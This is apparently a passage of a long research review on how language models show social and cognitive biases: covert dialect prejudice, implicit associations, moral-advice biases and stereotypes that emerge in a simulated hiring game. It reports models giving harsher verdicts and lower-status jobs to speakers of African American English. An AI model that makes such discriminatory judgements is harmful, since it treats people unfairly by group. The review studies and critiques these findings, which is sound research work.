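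Researchers could then repeat the last part of training on several versions of the text, changing only the share of sarcoidosis patients who are women, to 30%, 50%, 64% or 90%. A model that mirrors its data would match these shares, while one that amplifies bias would overshoot them, for example by making 98% of its invented sarcoidosis patients women after training on text where 64% are.

Patching would then be informative, because the researchers would have models that differ only in their skew. They could take the value at the end of "sarcoidosis" from the model trained on 50% women and insert it, without rescaling it, into the model trained on 90%. If the share of women fell towards the first model's level, the value at that layer would encode the skew as well as the gender. If the share did not change, the skew must depend on other tokens or layers.

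## Dialect prejudice and associations that models do not state

A model that invents a patient has to state or imply the patient's gender, so researchers can count the results. Bias is harder to detect when a model evaluates someone whose group the text only hints at. This is called covert bias, while overt bias appears when the text names the group. The same model can give favourable descriptions of a group that is named and still give negative evaluations of its members when the text only hints at their group.

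### The same tweet in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long played listeners the same message in two dialects and asked what each speaker is like. Because the content doesn't change, a difference in the answers reflects an attitude to the dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this "matched guise" technique to text, comparing African American English (AAE) with Standard American English (SAE). *Nature* published a version in August 2024 as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

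Their main material was 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "am" instead of "be". The researchers put each version into prompts such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. The score for an adjective x is

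q(x) = average over all pairs of log[P(x after the AAE tweet) / P(x after the SAE tweet)].

A positive score means the dialect makes the adjective more likely. The team also used unpaired tweets because speakers of the two dialects tend to write about different topics. The two sets of results were similar, so the team averaged them.

They tested 12 model versions: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. For the overt test, they replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White". The table compares the models' top five adjectives with those that people chose in surveys about African Americans.

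| Source | Top five adjectives |
| --- | --- |
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-3.5, race named | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-3.5, dialect only | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
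| GPT-4, dialect only | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The researchers separately tested eight features of the dialect, such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". All eight evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. Further tests indicated that a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar could not adequately explain the results.

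Dialect also affected the models' decisions. When the models matched occupations to the writers, occupation names were about 4.5% less likely after AAE (an average score of −0.046). The jobs most associated with AAE included cook, soldier and guard, and those least associated with it included psychologist, professor and economist. Occupations more strongly associated with AAE tended to have less prestige, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale for each 0.05 increase in score. This relationship was weak and not statistically significant in GPT-3.5, and the team could not test it in GPT-4 because its interface did not give all the probabilities.

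In hypothetical trials, the only evidence was one of the tweets, unrelated to any crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in SAE. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases.

### The comparison with surveys of people

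The verdicts show bias but not amplification, because no judges or jurors read the same tweets. The claim of amplification rests on the adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues scored each set of top five adjectives by averaging ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2. By this measure, the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than those from any of the surveys (1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012). The overt stereotypes of every model except GPT-2 were more positive than those from any survey.

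The covert stereotypes were also old-fashioned. GPT-3.5's covert ranking scored 0.47 against the 1933 survey and 0.23 against the 2012 one, where 1 is a perfect match with people's top five and chance would produce 0.16.

But people in the surveys judged African Americans as a named group, while models in the covert test judged the writer of a tweet. The closest equivalent of the surveys is the overt test, in which most of the models showed less prejudice than people. The proper human baseline for the covert test would be people's reactions to the same tweets, which the researchers did not collect. Those reactions might be harsh too. In a 2022 experiment that the paper cites, people who heard a Black speaker give an alibi judged him more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when he used AAE.

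The respondents of 2012 may not have been candid, which could explain part of the gap between them and the models. That explanation is less convincing for the respondents of 1933, who readily called African Americans lazy and stupid.

The scoring also differs, because survey participants picked the five adjectives that best described a group, whereas q ranks adjectives by how much the dialect changes their probability. If the dialect raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.1% to 0.2% and leaves "friendly" at 5%, "dirty" will be near the top of the list, although "friendly" is still 25 times as likely. Traits that a model associates equally with both kinds of writer cannot appear, which removes many of the harmless ones.

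The models' covert stereotypes are more negative than those recorded in the surveys, but this doesn't show that models amplify human prejudice against the dialect. The contrast between overt and covert bias within each model is much firmer, because the researchers scored both in the same way.

### Model size and human ratings

Larger models predicted AAE text better, so they were more familiar with the dialect, but they showed more covert prejudice and less overt prejudice. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite this study when they say that covert biases keep growing as models scale. The evidence for that growth is limited. The study's researchers sorted the models into four size classes, and the top class, above 10 billion parameters, could contain only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those two models also had different training data from the rest and were the only ones trained on human ratings.

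Hofmann's team compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, to examine the effect of human ratings. In the table, strength is the average score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of all the other adjectives.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourability, race named | −0.22 | +1.05 | Yes |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |
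| Strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |

A strength of 0.187 means that the dialect raised the probability of the stereotypical adjectives by about 21% relative to the others. The corresponding figure for GPT-3 is 17%. The paper argues that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism, but the gap between overt and covert bias widened because the overt answers improved while the covert ones stayed about the same. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which may differ in more than the use of ratings.

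Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers recognise overt racism and filter it out of the training text or train models against it, but do not do the same for covert racism, such as web parodies of Black speech. The scarcity of African American English in training data may also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections are in the dialect. It also cites research in which reward models, which stand in for human raters, tended to give lower scores to text in the dialect.

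### Newer models and other dialects

The largest test of recent models is Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). Between January and March 2026, he tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. In a separate experiment, he put names typical of different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies that were otherwise identical.

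| Judgement | AAE instead of SAE | Black name instead of white name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional tone | −77 points | – |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | – |
| Hireable | −31 points | +3 points |
| Intelligent | −18 points | – |
| Self-disciplined | −15 points | −6 points |

The figures are average differences in the percentage of "yes" answers. All 19 models rated writers of AAE as less hireable and people with Black names as more hireable. Like dialect, a name only hints at race, but auditors have used names to test for hiring discrimination for decades. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected the bias that is easiest to check.

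The very large gaps for tone and education call for some caution. Törnberg set the temperature to 0 wherever he could, so if the dialect lowers the probability of "yes" from 55% to 45%, the recorded answer changes from always "yes" to always "no". Many people would probably also call the SAE version more professional, and the study has no human baseline. The direction of the effect is still the same as in 2024. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the study doesn't cover the leading models of December 2026.

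Naming the group sometimes makes models more biased against it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate tweets for 12 traits. When the models saw two versions of a tweet together, telling DeepSeek and GPT-4 which one was in African American English increased their bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect.

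Hofmann's overt prompts named a race, whereas these named a dialect, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Developers may have trained models to speak well of Black people without training them to speak well of people who use a dialect. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied Hofmann's method to other models and reports that all of them were unfavourable to African Americans even when the prompt named the group.

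### Word associations and decisions

Dialect is one way to test for bias without asking about it directly. Another is psychologists' Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words and faces by pressing keys. Most people, including many who sincerely reject racism, respond faster when, for example, white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this test for language models.

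GPT-4 passed direct tests of bias. When a question gave too little information to decide between, for example, a Black and a white person, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. In 70 yes-or-no decisions about people whose race the prompt stated, it said "yes" for 90.8% of Black people and 89.2% of white people.

In the word association test, the model receives a list of words and has to write one of two labels after each. The labels might be "Julia" and "Ben", and the words might concern weddings and offices. The score is

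(share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1.

The score is 1 if Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, 0 if the words show no pattern, and −1 if the stereotype is completely reversed. If 3 of Julia's 7 words and 6 of Ben's 7 fit the stereotype, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

The researchers tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, Alpaca-7B, and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The models showed a bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and larger models generally had higher scores. These are some of the results from the main round of tests in spring 2024:

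| Association | GPT-4 | Average of the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Black" and "white" with bad and good words | 0.998 | 0.705 |
| Disability with bad words | 0.997 | 0.631 |
| Women with home, men with career | 0.762 | 0.357 |
| Women with humanities, men with science | 0.683 | 0.304 |
| Black and white people's names with bad and good words | −0.003 | −0.027 |
| Gay people with bad words | −0.126 | −0.117 |

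The contrast between the first row and the fifth raises a question about what the test measures. English also uses "black" to mean gloomy or sinister, senses unrelated to race, which may have contributed to GPT-4's nearly perfect score. Alternatively, the names may have been poor clues to race, since the test used family names such as Johnson and Miller. Scores could also change a great deal between rounds. Bai and colleagues' supplement reports that GPT-4 scored 0.892 for Hispanic names in the pilot study and −0.002 a few months later.

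In the second test, the model writes short profiles of two people from different groups and then assigns each of them one of two roles. For example, it might describe a married couple, Julia and Ben, and decide which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. An unbiased model would follow the stereotype in half of its decisions. Again the models were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test, and they refused about 20% of the requests. GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs, even though names had produced little or no consistent bias in the word test.

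Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the association and decision tasks in one prompt and fitted a logistic regression to test whether associations predict decisions. The coefficient was 0.986, so a one-point rise in the association score multiplies the odds of a discriminatory decision by e^0.986, or 2.68. The score is useful as a warning sign but does not predict decisions precisely. If GPT-4 discriminated in 50% of cases at a score of 0, for example, it would do so in 73% at a score of 1 and about 60% at 0.39, its average across all the stereotypes.

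It may also overstate the connection between associations and decisions. GPT-4 had its own word list in its context when it made the decision, and a model that has just written "wedding" next to "Julia" may simply stay consistent. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word lists. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also found a connection when it tested other models on more realistic tasks. Across ten models, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decisions.

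Both of Bai's tests compare a model with perfect neutrality rather than with people or training data, so neither measures amplification. Bai and colleagues also advise against comparing the scores directly with human IAT results, which depend on reaction times.

### The objection that the choices are artificial

Critics can object that people don't normally ask a chatbot to write "Julia" or "Ben" after a list of words. The tests don't allow "neither" as an answer, and they leave out the information that would normally determine the choice. In Hofmann's trials, a tweet was the only evidence, so there was nothing else to offset the effect of dialect. Hall and colleagues found that image classifiers relied most on group membership when other clues were weak, and language models may do the same. A model that reads a full case file or work history might give dialect much less weight.

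Bai and colleagues tested part of this objection by having GPT-4 describe one person at a time and answer "yes" or "no" to a role. It approved 91% of women for science, a much better result than in the paired test. Overall, however, it remained uneven:

| Person's group | Approved for the favourable role | Approved for the unfavourable role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginalised | 97% | 85% |
| Not marginalised | 93% | 59% |

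GPT-4 was less likely to give bad roles to other people than to marginalised people, but it did not keep marginalised people out of good roles. A test of good roles alone would miss this bias.

A forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference, but it cannot by itself create a consistent one. A model that had no preference and picked at random would favour each group equally often, so the average would be zero.

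*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* adds that many real systems make comparisons when they rank job applicants or decide which posts a moderator should see first. This is a good defence of paired tests in general, but a weaker one of these particular pairs, because an employer compares applicants with different qualifications, not two translations of one tweet. An experiment could best answer this objection by varying dialect or names in complete applications and measuring how much each changes the ranking compared with, say, an extra year of experience.

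### Reasoning effort

Lee and Lai (2025) avoided the problem of artificial answers by telling the models what to answer. Their study, *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measures how much text a model writes before it responds. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in November 2026, but the details here come from the September 2025 preprint.

Each prompt listed words for two groups and two categories, then gave a rule for pairing them. In one condition the rule followed the stereotype (men under "career" and women under "family"), and in the other it reversed the pairing. The model had to classify a single word, such as "Steve". Both rules are equally simple, so a model without the association should use about the same number of reasoning tokens for each. The researchers ran ten such tests, with 20 wordings each, on five models.

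| Model | Reasoning when the rule reversed a race or gender stereotype | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | Longer in all tests | 5.9%, mostly of reversed rules |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Longer in all but one test | One case |
| gpt-oss-20b | Longer in all but one test | 18.7%, about equally of both |
| Qwen3-8B | Longer in all tests | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Shorter in all tests | 21.3%, mostly of stereotypical rules |

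Across the tests, o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the association, while the differences for DeepSeek-R1 were smaller. Claude's reasoning discussed bias in 88% of cases and named the IAT in 16%, so it often recognised the kind of test. Lee and Lai attribute Claude's reversed results to safety training, but found that recognising the test did not explain the pattern.

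Longer reasoning suggests that the instruction conflicts with something the model has learned. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this interpretation. It found that reasoning models make an immediate guess and tend to reason excessively when their later steps contradict it. But the conflict need not involve prejudice, since all five models, including Claude, also wrote more when they had to put flowers under "unpleasant" and insects under "pleasant".

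The token counts don't show that a model would treat anyone unfairly, because the model was following instructions, and extra reasoning could even help it overcome a stereotype. They also don't show amplification, because a difference in tokens has no equivalent in the training text, and reaction times in people are only an analogy. To connect token use with harm, researchers would have to check whether the models with the largest differences in tokens also make the most biased decisions.

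The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning reduces bias in the answers themselves. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied widely between models and kinds of bias. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction.

### What each test leaves to explain

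Researchers tracing a bias to its cause can reach opposite conclusions depending on the test they use to detect it. If they compare GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 by asking about Black people, they will conclude that the later training removed a bias and try to find out how. Testing with dialect instead will show them that the bias barely changed, and they will look for its source in earlier training. Similarly, researchers who audited Törnberg's 19 models using only names would try to explain why the models favour Black applicants.

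*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* describes an attempt to reduce dialect bias by training Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the Standard American English version. After the training, bias fell for six of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. When it rated them in pairs, bias fell for four traits and rose for eight.

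Covert bias is also harder to locate inside a network. Ahsan and colleagues could copy an internal value from the word "Male" because that one word carried the information about gender. In a tweet in African American English, the clues are spread across the text, perhaps a "be" in one place, a missing "is" in another and an "ain't" at the end. A researcher would have to find where, if anywhere, the model combines them into a judgement about the writer.

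## Which training stage is responsible

The most direct way to trace a bias to a stage of training is to repeat that stage with one thing changed and the rest of the training kept the same. Any difference in the finished model must then come from the change or from chance. Such experiments are expensive, so researchers have mostly run them on fairly small open models. For larger models, they compare whatever versions the developer has published.

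### Pronouns in the last part of pretraining

Biderman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023, on Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They took a snapshot of each model from 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%. They kept the order fixed because it may affect a model's biases.

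They measured the effect with two benchmarks. A WinoBias sentence might describe a mover asking a librarian where the books are, and the model must choose "him" or "her" to refer to the librarian. A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means it has no preference. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than a less stereotyped version.

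WinoBias scores fell at every size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypical pronouns to favouring the opposite ones, and Biderman and colleagues report this reversal only at that size. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which started with more bias. General language ability declined very little.

Changing the pronouns that a model reads late in training can therefore change its stereotypes, even after it has read more than nine tenths of its text with the original ones. It is harder to tell how much of the old bias remained, because CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the models were changing or the benchmark was unreliable. The reversal in the largest model is also odd, because the swap put "she" near every occupation and should have made the model choose "her"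 more often for all of them. If half the occupations in the test are stereotypically female, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5. To score lower, it has to prefer "him" for some stereotypically female occupations, such as librarian.

The experiment shows that the text causes some of the bias, but not that the models amplified it, because the researchers did not compare the models' bias with the skew in the original text for each occupation. They also trained each model only once. They estimated that training with 25 random seeds (the numbers that set the starting weights and other random parts of training) would have cost about $10 million.

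### Moral advice before and after post-training

The clearest case for blaming post-training comes from a study of cognitive rather than social bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas, then compared versions of one model with and without post-training. Few studies of social bias include both a human baseline and a comparison of training stages, as this one does.

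The first of their four studies compared a representative US sample of 285 people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct on 22 problems. Nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 set the benefits of an action against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. On these, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction "omission bias". People have it too, so this is amplification relative to a human baseline.

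The second study, with 474 people, found another bias, which was that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, while people did not. (The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives 490 people.) According to the preprint, GPT-4o was the exception. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The table shows how the two biases differ.

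| Question | Always prefers inaction | Always answers "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you leave the meeting to help? | No (stays) | No (stays) |
| Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | Yes (stays) | No (leaves) |

A model that always answers "no" reverses its advice when the user rephrases the question, while one that prefers inaction at least gives the same advice under both phrasings. People showed no tendency to answer "no", so this bias is new rather than amplified.

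In the third study, 491 people and the models judged everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. The models again showed both biases, while people showed neither, according to Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025).

To look for the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat model showed strong biases. Because Centaur was also fine-tuned, this suggests that whether fine-tuning produces these biases depends on the data. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from the effort to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

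This is plausible. If raters slightly prefer cautious answers, preference training could turn that into a nearly unanimous "no", as in preference collapse. But the chat model differs from the base model in everything Meta did after pretraining, including the example answers and the preference training, so comparing the two can't show whether the raters caused the bias. A base model may also show no bias because it has not learned to treat the prompt as a question. If its answers are close to random, any bias will be hard to see.

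### Sensitivity to wording

Some researchers doubt that such tests measure moral preferences at all. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50,000 of these dilemmas. With the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model appeared to favour men and people of high status. It also appeared to favour action over inaction, unlike the models in Cheung's study. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. Swapping the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" also changed the results considerably.

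Llama 2 is older and smaller than the models in Cheung's study, and the dilemmas are different. The objection also barely weakens the finding about "no", which is itself a sensitivity to wording. It matters more for the comparison of training stages. A base model and a chat model may react differently to a question's format, so the difference between them could depend on the yes-or-no format. Asking both to choose between two described actions, in both orders and with several sets of labels, would help to check this.

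Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. They object that Cheung's 13 moral dilemmas are too few and cover only one kind of moral conflict. Their test has 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will give it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless you intervene, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who wants the deer to live should answer "no" and then "yes". Someone who answers "no" twice chooses inaction both times, although the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

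| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

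Answering at random would produce 25% in each of the first two columns, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either alone. Seven of the eight models lean towards "no", and Gemini leans towards "yes". The rates depend partly on how Lee and colleagues chose the scenarios. They kept those on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed, and these produced an average of about 30% double "no" answers, compared with 17% for a random sample from all 657 usable scenarios.

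The design removes the influence of the outcome, but "no" means inaction in both versions. A model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question will therefore appear biased toward inaction. Cheung and colleagues could distinguish the two tendencies because they also reversed the wording. Lee and colleagues' main comparison also has no human participants, so it cannot show amplification.

Meta presumably used much the same post-training for both Llama 3.1 models, yet in these results the smaller one gave two "no" answers more than four times as often as the larger one. If post-training produces the bias, the strength of the bias must also depend on the model being trained.

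### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this dependence directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, separately on two collections of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan consists of more than a thousand language tasks. They used three random seeds for each pairing of model and collection, which gave them 12 models.

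They then measured 32 cognitive biases, a few of them social, such as stereotyping. Each test compares a neutral prompt with one that contains a trigger. For anchoring, the trigger is an irrelevant number. Before asking how much money the model would allocate, the researchers ask whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers to the two prompts, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

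The random seed made some difference, and a bias near zero with one seed could be much stronger with another. Bias scores averaged over three seeds were more stable. Their correlation with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare the two possible sources, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point and grouped the points, first by base model and then by fine-tuning data. The silhouette score measures how much closer a model is to its own group than to the other group. It is near 0 if the groups overlap and near 1 if they are completely separate.

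| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which other developers had trained on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT conversations, showed the same pattern.

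Pretraining therefore had more influence than the choice of fine-tuning data, but "planted in pretraining" is a strong phrase for the size of the effect. A silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily, and models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases. Fine-tuning data also had a statistically significant effect when the researchers used the scores for individual scenarios instead of the 32 averages. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so "pretraining" here includes network design.

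The method may also have limited what fine-tuning could do. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The Llama and Mistral results reduce this concern somewhat because the developers of those models had trained all the weights. Pretraining one architecture on two different text collections would have complemented these experiments, but it was too expensive.

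### Why the verdicts differ

Cheung and colleagues attribute bias to post-training and Itzhak and colleagues attribute it to pretraining, but the two teams made different comparisons. Cheung's team tested whether a bias appears when a developer turns a base model into an assistant. Itzhak's team fine-tuned every model and tested whether the base model or the fine-tuning examples better explained the differences in bias between the resulting models.

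Some of the scores Itzhak and colleagues published for the original models show how both answers can be right. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure outcome.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
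| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning brought out the belief bias, but the base model largely determined its direction. T5 showed almost no belief bias before fine-tuning and a great deal after it, so comparing only those two versions would reasonably suggest that fine-tuning was the source. But when researchers fine-tuned T5 and OLMo on each other's data, most T5 models kept a positive score for valid arguments and most OLMo models a negative one. Itzhak and colleagues describe the bias as a latent one from pretraining that later training makes visible.

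The studies do not conflict, because each supports only a narrow claim. Cheung's result leaves open whether Meta's post-training would produce the same bias in every base model, and Itzhak's leaves open whether a base model would have the bias without fine-tuning. Itzhak's experiment also did not test human ratings, which Maier suspects, because its 12 models learned only from example answers. A fair test would apply two complete post-training procedures, including ratings, to each of two base models and measure omission bias in all four combinations.

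Training may also affect different biases differently. The excess of women in OLMo 3's stories was already in the base model and grew at each step of post-training. In GPT-3.5, training on human ratings seems to have changed overt bias about race much more than bias about dialect.

Even a bias from pretraining need not come from text that expresses it as a preference, so counting biased opinions in the training text can miss its source. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done even when those reports clearly gave no information about what people preferred. They suggest that scientific papers about a bias can be self-fulfilling, because a model may imitate the behaviour that a paper describes as a mistake.

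### Biases that form during use

Some biases arise without a source in the training text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring consultant in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a job by choosing among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It was told at once whether the hire succeeded and earned a point if so. The jobs fell into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

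A simple simulation shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the consultant fills the first vacancy in each class at random. It then keeps hiring the same group for that class until the group's failures outnumber its successes, and only then tries another. One run might begin like this:

| Round | Vacancy | Hired | Reason | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Doctor | Tufa | Random | Success |
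| 2 | Janitor | Weki | Random | Success |
| 3 | Lawyer | Reku | Random | Failure |
| 4 | Doctor | Tufa | One success | Success |
| 5 | Lawyer | Aima | Reku failed, so random choice among the others | Success |
| 6 | Janitor | Weki | One success | Failure |
| 7 | Janitor | Weki | One success, one failure | Success |
| 8 | Lawyer | Aima | One success | Success |

After eight rounds, the consultant has evidence that Tufas are good doctors, Wekis acceptable janitors and Rekus bad lawyers. Its records are accurate, but it has never seen a Weki doctor and will probably never see another Reku lawyer. Under this rule, the chance that a group's failures ever outnumber its successes is 0.1/0.9, or 11%. In the other 89% of cases, the first group to get a job in a class gets every later job in it. This can't be detected from the score, because the consultant would expect 36 successes in 40 rounds whichever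 groups it hired.

Language models are more complicated than this rule, but they ended up with similarly divided cities. Wu and colleagues measured the division with a stratification index:

SI = 2 − (average entropy of the groups' jobs).

The index is 0 if every group's jobs are spread evenly over the four classes and 2 if each group works in only one class. Fair random assignment scored 0.25, because 40 hires never divide evenly. People who had played the game in an earlier study scored 0.84. The leading models in the experiment averaged 1.39, about the score if each group had 85% of its jobs in one class and 15% in another. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, and Claude Sonnet 4, answering without written reasoning, scored 1.79. Newer and larger models divided the groups more than their predecessors. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

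Tufas become doctors because of chance results in the early rounds, which the model reads in its prompt. The reason can't be in the training text, because Tufas don't exist outside the game, and in another run the doctors may be Aimas. Models did learn in training to repeat what has worked, and training presumably explains why some do this more than others. But Wu and colleagues did not compare base models with assistants, so they can't say which stage teaches the habit.

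Wu and colleagues checked in two ways that the models had no prior associations with the invented names. First, they compared the same group's jobs in different runs, using a measure that is 0 if the pattern never changes. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so the patterns varied. Second, they asked the models for single hires with no history, 400 for each combination of model and prompt. Stratification was between 0.03 and 0.23, which they consider low because it is below the 0.25 of random assignment.

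That comparison is too lenient. Chance produces much less stratification in 400 hires than in 40, and by a rough calculation random assignment would score about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning scored 0.23, and its pattern varied least between runs (0.30). It probably started with a slight preference tied to the names or their order, which early successes then reinforced. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cleaner example, scoring about 0.04 on single hires and 0.60 for variation between runs.

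Several changes to the game support the explanation in terms of early choices:

- **Lower success rates.** With a 10% chance of success, most models divided the groups less. The simple rule above predicts this, since the first hire would usually fail and the consultant would try someone else.
- **Higher temperature.** Raising it to 1.5 produced no significant change in three of the four models tested, so the division doesn't result from cautious sampling.
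- **More information.** In a similar game about settling refugees, the models relied less on ethnic group when they also knew each person's age and education. Hair colour and the shape of a tattoo helped less.
- **A bonus for variety.** The first hire from a group in a class of jobs earned an extra point, the second half a point, the third a third, and so on. Almost all the models except Gemini then divided the groups even less than random assignment would.

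The bonus worked without any change to the weights, but Wu and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate when the groups actually differed in their suitability for jobs.

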